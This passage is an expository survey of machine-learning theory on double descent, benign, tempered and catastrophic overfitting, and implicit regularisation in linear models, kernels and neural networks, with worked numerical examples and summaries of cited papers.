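Belkin et al. (2019) fitted models to 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and varied the number of features. Test error first traced the textbook U-shaped curve, then peaked at 10,000 features, where the model couldn't classify digits at all. Beyond the peak, it fell below the bottom of the U. The length of the fitted weight vector peaked at the same place and then shrank. A kernel machine, which is the limit of infinitely many features, had lower test error than any of the finite models. They found similar curves on photographs,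 speech and text.

Test error also depends on which exact fit the model uses. Sa-Couto, Ramos and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the double descent curve in Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment with 3,000 digits, but used a tiny penalty to pull the weights towards a random point instead of towards zero. They got double descent with the point at zero, but as they moved it further away, the fits beyond the threshold got worse, until the second descent disappeared. Adding features makes better exact fits possible, but test error only falls if something in the training favours those fits.

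The evidence from Belkin and colleagues for ordinary neural networks is weaker. They trained two-layer networks on 4,000 digits and found that test error peaked at about 40,000 weights, the expected threshold for perfect fit. Below the threshold, they started each network from the trained weights of a smaller one, and above it they started from random weights. Sa-Couto and colleagues moved the size at which the switch happened, and the second descent moved with it. When they never switched, test error kept rising as the networks grew. This suggests that the switch in starting weights produced much of the pattern in that experiment. However, Belkin and colleagues had also trained networks from random weights at every size and saw double descent there too, with more variation between runs.

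### Deep networks

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) provide much stronger evidence in *Deep Double Descent*. They trained every network from scratch and varied the width of the layers in three architectures: simple five-layer convolutional networks, ResNets (deep image classifiers with connections that skip layers) and Transformers that translate between languages.

Label noise made the peak much clearer. On CIFAR-10 with its original labels, the test error of ResNets only levelled off near the threshold. Replacing some of the labels with random wrong ones turned the plateau into a peak, and more noise moved the peak towards larger models. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, test error peaked even without added noise, as it did for the translation models. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore think the underlying cause is a mismatch between the model and the task, of which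 label noise is one example. A pattern too complicated for the network to learn would have the same effect as random labels, even if a perfect predictor could get every label right.

The number of weights doesn't reliably predict where test error peaks, because the peak also depends on the training method. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran et al., 2019) defines the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no training error. The paper conjectures that raising this complexity lowers test error when it is well below or well above the size of the training set, but may raise test error when the two are close. The conjecture is imprecise because the paper has no principled rule for how much training error counts as "almost none" or how close the two must be for test error to rise. The paper also tests two further predictions that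 follow from the conjecture.

A network that trains for longer can fit more examples, so a large network should pass through the interpolation threshold during a single run. On CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, the test error of large ResNets fell, rose and then fell again as training continued. Medium-sized networks ended near the threshold and did best if training stopped early, while small ones kept improving throughout. This peak during training appeared only in experiments with added label noise.

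Second, more data can hurt. A larger training set takes a larger model to fit, so it moves the threshold to the right, and a model that was well beyond the peak can end up on it. With 200 features, the formulas in the worked example give an excess risk of 1.51 for 100 examples, about 198 for 198 examples, and 1.01 for 400. The effect is milder in real networks. Transformers of some sizes translated worse after training on 18,000 sentences than on 4,000, and some convolutional networks did not improve with four times as many images.

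Not every experiment shows the full curve. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) found that the test error of networks with one hidden layer on MNIST kept falling beyond the threshold. In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), accuracy on MNIST rose only from 95.4% at the threshold to 96.9% with 93 times as many weights as needed, whereas the accuracy of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 rose from about 28% to 72%. The choice of loss also matters, according to *Understanding Overparametrization in Survival Models through Interpolation* (2025), which studies models that predict the time until an event such as death.

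The explanation is also less certain for deep networks. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) notes that theorists can describe the peak rigorously in linear, random-feature and kernel models, but that the situation is more complex in nonlinear deep networks. Nakkiran and colleagues found that averaging the predictions of several networks helped a lot near the threshold, which is indirect evidence that variance causes the peak in deep networks too.

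### Regularisation can remove the peak

If huge weights cause the peak, penalising them should remove it. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues proved that this works for ridge regression with isotropic Gaussian inputs. With the best penalty, expected test error never rises as the training set grows. It also never rises with model size when each model is fitted to a random projection of the inputs.

In the worked example, the best penalty $\lambda$ equals the number of features. With this penalty, a large-sample approximation to their formula gives an excess risk of about 0.6 at both 98 and 102 features, compared with about 100 for the unpenalised fits. At 1,000 features the excess risk is about 0.95, and the penalty barely helps because the error there comes mainly from lost signal rather than noise.

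They also trained five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 with different amounts of weight decay. Networks trained with little or none showed double descent. When they chose the best amount for each network size, test error fell almost steadily as the networks grew, though no single amount was best for every size. Early stopping usually has a similar effect, since it keeps the network from fitting the data exactly. Nakkiran and colleagues found one exception, again on CIFAR-100, where the peak in test error remained even with the best stopping time.

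Tuning the ridge penalty doesn't guarantee that test error falls as examples are added. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues constructed a problem with one clean feature and one very noisy feature, where the error with the best penalty rises from below 8.157 with one example to above 8.179 with two. The noisy feature needs a strong penalty and the clean one a weak penalty, but ridge regression applies the same penalty to both. A penalty also doesn't always help. In the hidden-variable model of Hastie and colleagues, the best penalty shrinks to zero when there are many more features than examples, so the exact fit is as good as any ridge solution.

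### Whether the horizontal axis measures complexity

Double descent seems to contradict the textbook U-shaped test error curve only if parameter count is a good measure of complexity. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that it isn't, at least for the non-neural methods Belkin and colleagues tested.

Decision trees are the clearest case. A tree sorts inputs into groups, called leaves, and predicts the average label in each. In the original double descent experiment, the model first grew by adding leaves to one tree, then, once that tree could grow no further, by averaging more trees. Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately and found no double descent. Test error followed a U-shaped or L-shaped curve as the number of leaves increased, and fell as the number of trees increased. When they started averaging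 earlier, the peak in the original curve moved or disappeared.

Linear regression has a similar switch, but it is harder to see. Up to the threshold, each new feature adds a coefficient fitted to the labels. Beyond it, the minimum-norm fit is equivalent to compressing all the features into $n$ combinations without using the labels, then fitting one coefficient for each combination. More features improve the combinations but don't add coefficients. By compressing to fewer than $n$ combinations, Curth and colleagues produced a second descent in models that never fit the data exactly. They also produced several peaks by alternating between adding coefficients and adding features to the compression step.

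They then replaced the raw number of parameters with an effective number. All of these methods predict with a weighted sum of the training labels. If $s_i(x)$ is the weight on training label $i$ when the model predicts for input $x$, the effective number of parameters is

$$n \times \text{the average over inputs of } \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(x)^2.$$

For a method that averages the labels of the $k$ nearest training examples, the effective number of parameters is $n/k$. For an interpolating linear model, it is $n$ on the training inputs, because each prediction copies one label, but it can be much smaller on test inputs. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the effective number of parameters on test inputs, the second descent ran back toward smaller values and the curves became ordinary U shapes.

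This removes the apparent conflict with the textbooks, but the new measure is closely tied to what it explains. With independent noise of equal variance, the average sum of squared weights is the prediction variance divided by the noise variance. In the worked example, this makes the effective number 100 times the variance, or about 10,000 at 102 features and about 11 at 1,000. The lower count shows that the larger model is less sensitive to noise, which we already knew from the variance, but not whether the model has kept the signal.

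Curth and colleagues deliberately left out deep networks. In a follow-up, *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) approximated each small training step as linear to write a network's predictions in terms of the training labels. In networks with one hidden layer trained to distinguish cats from dogs, the effective number of parameters kept rising on training pictures but fell on test pictures as the networks grew past the interpolation threshold. This extends the argument to shallow networks trained with squared loss. Whether it holds for the ResNets and Transformers above remains unsettled, and the calculation probably takes too much computation for very large networks.

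Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reaches a similar conclusion using effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in weight space that the data determine. He shows that it falls along with test error in both a ResNet and a linear random-feature model. Curth and colleagues had objected that a closely related count does not fall past the threshold in linear regression. Researchers agree that the raw number of parameters is misleading, but they disagree about what should replace it, even for linear models.

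## How a linear model can fit noise and still predict well

In the worked example of double descent, every feature had the same variance, so adding enough features to dilute the label noise also destroyed most of the signal. Suppose instead that a few features vary a lot and determine the label, while many others barely vary. A linear model can then fit every noisy label exactly and still predict almost as well as possible, with excess risk that tends to zero as the data grow. This is called benign overfitting. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when it happens for the minimum-norm interpolator, the exact fit that gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero.

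### Two ways of counting directions

Inputs have principal directions, which are perpendicular directions along which they vary without correlation. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the variances along these directions, strongest first. Bartlett, Long and colleagues set aside the $k$ strongest directions, add up the variances of the rest to get a total $T_k$, and define two effective ranks:

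$$r_k = \frac{T_k}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{T_k^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2 + \lambda_{k+2}^2 + \dots}.$$

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal the number of directions. Unequal variances lower both, and $r_k$ usually drops further because it compares the total with the single largest variance.

The theorem counts a direction as strong if it is among the first $k^*$, where $k^*$ is the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a fixed multiple of the number of examples $n$. Let $\sigma^2$ be the noise variance and $w^*$ the best weight vector. If $r_0$ is no larger than $n$, the excess risk is at most, up to constants and a factor for confidence,

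$$\|w^*\|^2\,\lambda_1\sqrt{\frac{r_0}{n}} \;+\; \sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right).$$

The term with $\sigma^2$ is the error added by fitting noise. Bartlett, Long and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, so this error can't be much smaller than the formula gives. If $k^*$ exceeds a certain fraction of $n$, the added error is at least a constant fraction of the noise variance.

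The data must have far fewer strong directions than training examples, and far more weak directions than examples. The weak directions must also have similar enough variances for the noise to spread thinly over them, and their total variance must be small compared with $n$, or the model loses the signal. Overparameterisation is therefore necessary but not sufficient for benign overfitting in this setting.

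### What the weak directions do

Take 1,000 training examples, 10 strong directions with variance 1, and 100,000 weak directions with variance $e$. For $e = 0.001$, $r_0$ is only 110, but once we set aside the 10 strong directions, both effective ranks are 100,000. So $k^* = 10$ for any moderate choice of the constant, and noise costs about

$$\frac{10}{1{,}000} + \frac{1{,}000}{100{,}000} = 0.02$$

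of its variance, up to constants. The first 0.01 is the ordinary price of estimating 10 weights from 1,000 noisy examples. A model with only the 10 strong features would pay it too.

The other 0.01 comes from the weak features. It is small because random vectors in 100,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular, and the cosine of the angle between two of them is typically about 0.003. The model can correct its output on one training example by adding a small multiple of that example's weak features to its weights, which barely changes its outputs on the other examples. On a new input, each correction contributes about 0.003 times the noise it fitted, with a random sign. A thousand corrections add up to roughly $0.003 \times \sqrt{1{,}000} \approx 0.1$ times the typical noise, giving a variance of 0.01 that doesn't depend on $e$.

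The signal does depend on $e$. Whatever error the strong features leave on a training example, the weak features have to remove, and this makes the weight vector longer. Removing errors $u_1, \dots, u_n$ takes weak weights with a squared length of about $\sum u_i^2/(100{,}000e)$. The shortest exact fit therefore chooses the strong weights to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^2 + 100{,}000e \times (\text{squared length of the strong weights}).$$

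This is ridge regression on the 10 strong features, with a penalty of $100{,}000e$ that nobody added. Since each strong direction has a total squared size of about 1,000 in the training data, the model keeps a fraction $1{,}000/(1{,}000 + 100{,}000e)$ of the signal. With signal and noise variances of 1, the approximate results are:

| Variance of each weak direction | Equivalent ridge penalty | Share of the signal kept | Excess risk from lost signal | Excess risk from noise |
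|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10 | 99% | 0.0001 | 0.020 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 91% | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.013 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 9% | 0.83 | 0.010 |

Overfitting is close to benign in the top two rows. In the bottom two, noise harms the predictions even less, but the model shrinks the signal too much, which is a milder form of the failure in the isotropic example.

The signal must also lie in the strong directions. The model recovers only about 1% of any true weight on a weak feature, because 1,000 examples can't determine 100,000 weights. Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*, set out the conditions now known to be necessary and sufficient for the minimum-norm interpolator to predict well. These conditions include the two noise terms above, a limit on the total variance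 of the weak directions, and a requirement that the part of the signal in those directions contributes almost nothing.

### A simple part and a spiky part

The fitted model in this example has two parts. The 10 strong features give a smooth prediction, an ordinary ridge fit that classical theory explains. The weak features add a correction that equals the remaining error at each training input and is close to zero almost everywhere else. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin call these the simple component and the spiky component, and they find the same split in every case they review where an exact fit to noisy data predicts well.

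Interpolation can also work without high-dimensional features. Kernel smoothing predicts with a weighted average of the training labels, giving more weight to nearby examples. If the weight grows without limit as the distance shrinks to zero, the prediction at a training input must equal its label. A short distance away, the prediction averages the labels of many neighbours, so their noise averages out. With a suitable kernel width, this method interpolates and still learns at the best possible rate.

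Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin use the term "self-induced regularization" for the ridge-like effect of the weak directions. This effect comes from the variances in the data, whereas implicit bias comes from gradient descent, which favours short weight vectors. Benign overfitting needs both, and even a short exact fit predicts well only if the data have enough weak directions.

They conjecture that deep networks split in the same way, but the evidence is limited. *Mind the spikes* (2023) deliberately builds in the split by adding a spiky component to the smooth activation function that each unit of a network applies. In a simple example, the trained network's ordinary ReLU component contained the learned signal and the added component contained the spikes. Whether such networks separate signal from noise on complex data remains open.

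### How narrow the conditions are

Benign overfitting is fairly easy to arrange in finite dimensions. Bartlett, Long and colleagues take inputs whose variances decay exponentially, which alone would rule out benign overfitting, and add a little independent noise of equal variance to every feature. Overfitting is then benign if the number of features grows faster than the number of examples, $n$, and the total added variance is small compared with $n$ but not exponentially small. If it is exponentially small, too many of the directions with decaying variance count as strong.

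With infinitely many directions and a fixed distribution, the condition is very narrow. If the variances fall like $1/k^2$, the total beyond direction $k$ is about $1/k$, so $r_k$ is about $k$. It only reaches a multiple of $n$ when $k$ does, which leaves as many strong directions as examples, and noise keeps costing a constant share of its variance. Variances that fall like $1/k$ are spread out enough, but their sum is infinite. Among variances of the form

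$$\lambda_k = \frac{1}{k^{\alpha}\,(\ln (k+1))^{\beta}},$$

overfitting is benign only if $\alpha$ is exactly 1 and $\beta$ is greater than 1. Even then it can take enormous amounts of data. For $\beta = 2$, the formula for the noise cost shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln n$, so going from a thousand examples to a million only halves it.

This matters for kernel regression, which usually has infinitely many directions. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin describe a kernel for which benign overfitting is impossible when the inputs have a fixed number of coordinates, and others for which it occurs as that number grows. Overfitting that isn't benign may still give a useful result, in which case it is called tempered overfitting.

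The theorem also assumes that the inputs are mixtures of independent components with light tails, so extreme values are very rare. Light tails are not essential, since *Benign overfitting without concentration* (Shang, 2021) uses the same kind of effective rank to derive a sufficient condition for benign overfitting with heavy-tailed inputs. The independence assumption is a bigger obstacle to applying the theorem to neural networks. Very wide networks behave like linear models with a huge but finite number of features, whose variances can decay slowly, which looks promising for benign overfitting. But those features are not mixtures of independent components, so Bartlett, Long and colleagues say their results do not directly apply.

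### One fit cannot suit every problem

Another limit is that whether a model predicts well depends on the loss used to measure its errors. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (Shamir, 2022) starts from the fact that an exact fit has zero training loss under many loss functions. The shortest weight vector with zero squared error on the training data is therefore also the shortest one with zero absolute error. But the best prediction is the mean of the possible labels under squared loss and the median under absolute loss. When the mean and median differ, the same model can't be optimal for both losses.

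Suppose the only strong feature is the constant 1, and the label is 5 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The mean label is 1 and the median is 0. With enough weak features to absorb the noise, the minimum-norm interpolator predicts about 1 on new inputs, which is optimal under squared loss. Its expected absolute error is about 1.6, whereas always predicting 0 would give 1. Whether overfitting is benign can therefore depend on the loss used to measure test error, even with the same data and weights.

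Squared loss doesn't guarantee success either. In another of Shamir's examples, the strong feature $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1 (he allows any symmetric range), the label is $e^x$, and the weak features have a variance proportional to $e^x$. The best linear predictor has a slope of about 1.1, but the interpolator's slope tends to zero. Where the weak features are larger, they can correct the strong feature's errors with smaller weights, so the minimum-norm fit penalises those errors less. In effect, it multiplies each example's squared error by $1/e^x$, which changes the best line. If the true relationship were linear, the reweighting would do no harm, since the same line would fit everywhere. The theorem of Bartlett, Long and colleagues assumes a linear relationship.

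Shamir proves similar failures for a single neuron with a nonlinear output. I read these results as a serious restriction on regression, because real relationships are rarely exactly linear in the features that matter.

Classification is more forgiving, since only the sign of the output counts. Here the relevant exact fit is the max-margin classifier, which needs an output of at least 1 in the correct direction on every training example. If the strong features already provide that, the example needs nothing from the weak ones. Otherwise the weak features have to supply the shortfall, and the squared length this takes is proportional to the squared shortfall. Shamir proves that the classifier therefore behaves as though it minimised the expected value of

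$$\max(0,\ 1 - y\,f(x))^2$$

using only the strong features, where $y$ is the label (+1 or −1) and $f(x)$ is their contribution to the output. This is the squared hinge loss.

Benign overfitting then depends on whether minimising this loss also gives the fewest mistakes. Shamir shows that it does for almost any strong features that separate the clean classes with a gap, provided that a small enough share of the labels is flipped at random. With some additional symmetry, this holds for any share below one half. For some distributions, however, it fails completely. His proofs need the number of weak features to grow faster than the cube of the number of examples, which suggests more than a billion features for 1,000 examples, so they cover only extreme overparameterisation.

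### Other measures of length

All of this assumes that length means the square root of the sum of squared weights, which suits plain gradient descent. Many current networks use optimisers such as Adam and Muon, which can favour other norms. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, study the family

$$\|w\|_p = \left(\sum_i |w_i|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

The $p$-norm of the weights is their usual Euclidean length when $p = 2$ and the sum of their absolute values when $p = 1$. As $p$ grows without limit, the norm approaches the absolute value of the largest weight. In some settings, Adam favours solutions for which this limiting norm is small.

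They prove that benign overfitting can occur for every $p$ above 1, without assuming Gaussian inputs, but the requirements depend on $p$. In their guarantee for $p = 2$, the number of weak features must be much larger than $n$. For 1,000 examples, it must be much larger than about 32,000 when $p = 1.5$ and much larger than $10^{16}$ when $p = 1.1$. At the other extreme, where the norm is the size of the largest weight, 100,000 weak features must each have a variance well below $10^{-7}$. All the weak weights can grow together without raising this norm more than a single one would, so the model fits the data with weak features at the expense of the signal unless those features are extremely weak.

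Benign overfitting can fail at $p = 1$. Koehler and colleagues showed that it occurs there for some Gaussian inputs if the number of features grows faster than exponentially with the number of examples. Barzilai and Shamir keep the same variances but let each feature take only two values, $+s$ or $-s$. With enough features, every possible pattern of signs across the training examples appears in some feature. The total size of the weights needed to remove the errors then depends only on the largest error, so the strong weights adjust to reduce that error. With Gaussian features, it depends on the sum of squared errors. Barzilai and Shamir construct a noise distribution for which the excess risk is at least $\sigma^2 \ln n/9$ with probability at least one fifth, and this lower bound grows with the number of examples $n$. The construction needs over 40 million features for 20 examples, but it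 shows that the Gaussian result doesn't carry over to all well-behaved data.

The $p = 1$ norm is a popular choice when only a few features matter because it tends to set the other weights to zero, but this is a disadvantage for absorbing noise. Adamczak and colleagues recount an earlier result for Gaussian inputs with $n^2$ features, only one of which is relevant. The excess risk falls only like $\sigma^2/\ln n$ for $p = 1$, but almost as fast as $\sigma^2/n$ for a $p$ slightly above 1. According to *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025), Chatterji and Long proved that $p = 1$ can be exponentially slower than $p = 2$ when few features matter. A norm that suits the signal can therefore be a bad choice for an exact fit, because it also determines which weights absorb the noise.

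### A bound that covers every short exact fit

Bartlett, Long and colleagues analyse one particular solution, so their theorem leaves open whether its short length is what makes it work. Koehler and colleagues answer this with their uniform convergence bound for short exact fits. For Gaussian inputs, if $B$ is at least the length of the true weights, every exact fit with a length of at most $B$ has a test error of at most about

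$$\frac{B^2\,T}{n},$$

where $T$ is the total variance of the weak directions.

They then show that an exact fit exists with a length of about $\|w^*\| + \sigma\sqrt{n/T}$. The second term is the length it takes to fit the noise. Using this for $B$ bounds the test error of the minimum-norm interpolator by about

$$\left(\sigma + \|w^*\|\sqrt{T/n}\right)^2.$$

If $T/n$ shrinks to zero, this bound tends to $\sigma^2$, the lowest possible error. A bound twice as large would tend to $2\sigma^2$, so it could not show that overfitting is benign, even with unlimited data.

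In the earlier example with $\sigma = 1$ and $\|w^*\| = 1$, the formula gives 1.73 for $e = 0.001$ and 1.21 for $e = 0.0001$, while the true test errors are about 1.03 and 1.02. The formula's values leave out correction terms that are large at 1,000 examples and vanish only with much more data. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining the limit than for predicting the error at this size.

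The bound also applies if gradient descent stops at a fit slightly longer than the shortest one. If most of the length comes from fitting noise, a fit 10% longer than the minimum has a test error of at most about $1.21\sigma^2$, and one twice as long has at most about $4\sigma^2$. A short length is therefore enough to limit the test error, but the bound guarantees near-optimal prediction only when the length is very close to the minimum.

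Bartlett and Long proved that no tight bound on the excess risk can depend only on the fitted model and the sample size. Koehler and colleagues reply that this result excludes bounds that ignore the training error, whereas their bound requires that error to be zero. I think the reply succeeds for Gaussian linear regression. Extending the argument to non-Gaussian inputs and to deep networks remains open.

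### When an exact fit wastes data

Even without label noise, an exact fit can use the data poorly. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Ranade and Sahai (2026) study a linear model whose inputs have one strong direction with variance 100 and 50,000 weak directions, each with variance 1. The label is the strong coordinate divided by 10, so always predicting zero gives a test error of 1. In the training set, the strong coordinate is always 10 and the label is always 1. The weak parts of the training inputs are exactly perpendicular to one another and equally long. The model has no built-in information about which direction is strong.

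With 500 examples, the minimum-norm interpolator has a test error of 0.25. The weak directions act like a ridge penalty of 50,000, and the strong direction's total squared size is also 50,000 ($500 \times 100$), so the model keeps half the signal. The best linear combination of the training inputs needs about 15 examples to reach the same test error.

To see how, average 15 training inputs. The average has a strong coordinate of 10, and its weak part has a squared length of $50{,}000/15$, or about 3,333. Use a multiple $a$ of this average as the weight vector:

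1. The correct weight on the strong coordinate is 0.1, which requires $a = 0.01$.
2. On a training input, the output is $a \times (100 + 3{,}333)$, because the average contains a copy of that input's weak part. Fitting the label 1 therefore requires $a \approx 0.0003$, which keeps only 3% of the signal and gives a test error of 0.94.
3. On a new input, the weak part adds only random error, with a variance of $3{,}333a^2$. The best balance between this error and the lost signal is $a = 0.0075$, which gives a test error of 0.25.

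With $a = 0.0075$, the model outputs about 26 on every training example instead of 1. Its squared training error is over 600, far worse than always predicting zero. Ranade and Sahai call this benign misfitting. They prove that with roughly 5 to 500 training examples, a linear combination of the training inputs can predict well only if it fits the training labels badly. Adding other directions to the weights doesn't help on average, because there is no way to tell from the data which ones would. Combining the examples nonlinearly can avoid the bad fit.

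Ordinary regularisation would make predictions worse here because the weak directions already shrink the signal too much. The best ridge penalty is negative, about −49,500, and cancels almost all of the weak directions' effect.

Training can also produce such a model. By Ranade and Sahai's formulas, when SGD goes once through 100 examples with a large step size, the test error falls to about 0.07, compared with 0.70 for the interpolator on the same data, while the training error rises to about 24. Going through the examples again increases both errors, because each step overshoots the label by so much that revisiting an example is unstable.

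The training inputs in this model are deliberately artificial, but Ranade and Sahai report that the same effect appears in a companion paper, where training and test inputs come from the same Gaussian distribution. The advantage also depends on getting the size of the output right. The best predictor is the interpolator multiplied by a constant, about 26 for 15 examples, so the two always agree on the sign, and a classifier that used only the sign would gain nothing from the bad fit.

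## How much fitted noise harms neural networks

A linear model can fit label noise with little increase in test error if its inputs have enough weak directions. Photographs and text may not have this structure, and a neural network that fits a wrong label might repeat the mistake on similar inputs. Researchers measure the harm by tracking test error as the training set grows. A perfect fit is harmless in the long run if more data removes the effect of the noise. Otherwise, the wrong labels the network has fitted still raise its test error even when the training set is large.

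### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by the limit of their expected test error as the number of training examples grows. Overfitting is benign if the limit is the Bayes risk. It is tempered if the limit is higher than the Bayes risk but still finite for squared error, or better than random guessing for classification. It is catastrophic if squared error grows without bound, or if a classifier ends up no better than guessing. The method can change as the number of examples grows, for example by using a wider network, but the source of the data stays the same. Much of the linear theory instead lets the number of features grow with the number of examples.

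These categories also cover methods that never fit noise. For example, a straight line fitted to a curved relationship is tempered because its error settles above the minimum. To isolate the effect of noise, Mallinar and colleagues use a noise profile, which plots the limiting test error against the amount of noise added to the training labels. They estimate the limit from their largest training sets and usually test on clean labels.

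The simplest example is one-nearest-neighbour classification, which copies the label of the most similar training example. Suppose the input determines the true class, and someone flips a fraction $q$ of the training labels at random. With enough data, the nearest neighbour of a new input almost always has the same true class, but its label is wrong with probability $q$. The error on clean labels therefore tends to $q$. With 20% of labels flipped, the method gets 80% of new inputs right, and more data won't improve that. If the test labels contain the same noise, the prediction and the test label disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability $2q(1-q)$, or 32%. The best classifier has an error of 20% on the same labels.

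Taking a majority vote among the $k$ nearest neighbours reduces the damage. According to *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026), the limiting error for a fixed odd $k$ depends on the probability that more than half of $k$ independent labels are wrong. On clean test labels, this gives the following noise profiles:

| Training labels flipped | Error, k = 1 | Error, k = 3 | Error, k = 11 |
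|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 40% | 35.2% | 24.7% |

The method stays tempered for any fixed $k$ and becomes benign if $k$ grows slowly with the number of examples. But only $k = 1$ interpolates, so the improvement comes from giving up the perfect fit.

### Networks trained on noisy pictures

Mallinar and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet to tell four classes of animals from four classes of vehicles in CIFAR-10, with up to half of the training labels flipped. The network fitted every training label, including the flipped ones. Its error on clean test pictures rose with the share of flipped labels, and larger training sets did not remove the increase. In their classification experiments, the plots of test error against the share of flipped labels approached straight lines with a slope of about one, so flipping another 10% of the labels added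 about 10 percentage points of error, much as it does for a one-nearest-neighbour classifier.

They found the same pattern in the ten-class version of CIFAR-10 and in a single run of a different architecture on a larger set of photographs. It even appeared in a task where the correct label was always +1. They drew inputs at random from a sphere in 10 dimensions, flipped some labels to −1 and trained a three-layer network. With up to 360,000 examples, the network still did not predict +1 everywhere.

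The image experiments can only suggest what happens as the training set grows without limit, since the two-class version of CIFAR-10 has just 40,000 training images. Mallinar and colleagues also leave open whether networks overfit benignly or catastrophically on other tasks.

Label noise did much less harm when training stopped early. Wide ResNets learned to distinguish zeros from ones in photographs of house numbers, with the stopping time chosen by cross-validation, which means testing on held-out parts of the training data. As the training set grew, their error on clean labels approached zero even with a lot of label noise. When the same architecture was trained to interpolation, its error rose roughly linearly with the amount of label noise. Simpler networks trained on MNIST for a single pass through the data also behaved benignly.

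In one regression experiment, the correct output was always 1, and the training labels had noise with a variance of 1. The network's test error quickly fell almost to its minimum. It began to rise once the training error dropped below the noise variance, which is only possible by fitting some of the noise, and it levelled off above the minimum. Stopping training before this rise would have given a lower test error. Zhang and colleagues saw no benefit from early stopping on CIFAR-10, but they tested it with the original labels, which contain few mistakes.

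### How a kernel multiplies noise

For kernel regression, Mallinar and colleagues could calculate the cost. As in the linear theory, let $\lambda_i$ be the variances of the kernel's features along their principal directions. For an exact fit to $n$ examples with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the test error on noisy labels tends to the limit of

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{n - \sum_i L_i^2}, \qquad L_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \kappa},$$

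where $\kappa$ is the number that makes the $L_i$ add up to $n$. Each $L_i$ is the share of the signal in direction $i$ that the model recovers. An exact fit has to spread a total of $n$ over all the directions. If it recovers $n$ directions completely and ignores the rest, the sum of squares is also $n$ and the error is infinite, as at the peak of double descent. If it spreads the total thinly over far more than $n$ directions, the sum of squares is small compared with $n$ and the noise costs almost nothing.

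Many kernels lie in between. If the variances follow a power law, $\lambda_i = i^{-a}$ with $a > 1$, the sum of squares tends to $n(a-1)/a$. The test error then tends to $a\sigma^2$, so the excess risk is $(a-1)\sigma^2$. With $a = 2$, fitting the noise makes the test error twice the lowest possible error.

The neural tangent kernel of a plain ReLU network and the Laplacian kernel both have $a = 1 + 1/d$ when the inputs lie on a sphere of dimension $d$. Both are tempered, with an excess risk of about $\sigma^2/d$, so at $d = 10$ fitting the noise adds about a tenth of the noise variance to the risk. The derivation isn't fully rigorous, because it treats the kernel's features as independent Gaussian variables. Simulations with Gaussian features match the formula well. For the real Laplacian kernel, the excess risk also fell in proportion to $1/d$, though the experiments couldn't determine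 the exact constant.

The variances of the Gaussian kernel fall faster than any power law, so its overfitting is catastrophic in the limit of infinite data. Yet Belkin, Ma and Mandal got good predictions from exact Gaussian-kernel fits to noisy labels. Mallinar and colleagues suggest this is because, in high dimensions, the error starts to grow only with enormous amounts of data. In 1,000 dimensions, they saw no sign of catastrophic overfitting with up to a million examples. The limit can therefore be a poor guide to results on datasets of ordinary size.

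### Proofs that depend on dimension

The first proofs of benign overfitting in nonlinear networks require inputs with many coordinates. *Training shallow ReLU networks on noisy data using hinge loss* describes a 2022 result by Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett for two-layer networks with a smoothed variant of ReLU. The inputs come from well-separated clusters, and gradient descent minimises the logistic loss, a standard loss for classification. After enough steps, the network fits every noisy label, and its error on new data is close to the best possible. But Mallinar and colleagues note that the proof needs the number of examples to be at most roughly proportional to the number of coordinates. In a later result by Frei and colleagues, the inputs are nearly perpendicular and the trained network is equivalent to a particular linear classifier, so the theorem gives little insight into what nonlinearity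 adds.

In *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) prove that the input dimension can change the type of overfitting. They return to the task where the correct label is always +1 and a fraction $p$ of labels is flipped, and study two-layer ReLU networks. Their theorems apply to candidates for the smallest weights that give every training example an output of size at least 1 with the same sign as its training label. Gradient descent with very small steps approaches such candidates once it has fitted all the labels, but it may not find the smallest weights.

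In one dimension, the error on clean labels lies between constant multiples of $p^5$ and $\sqrt{p}$ for large samples. If no small change to the weights can reduce their norm further, the error is proportional to $p$. Neither result depends on the width, as long as the network can fit the data.

To see why more data doesn't help, suppose the training inputs 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 have labels +1, −1 and +1, where the −1 is a flipped label. Between the last two points, the output rises in a straight line from −1 to +1, so it is negative up to 0.515, and every new input between 0.51 and 0.515 gets the wrong answer. More examples narrow the gaps between inputs but bring proportionally more flipped labels, so the total length of the wrong intervals stays about the same.

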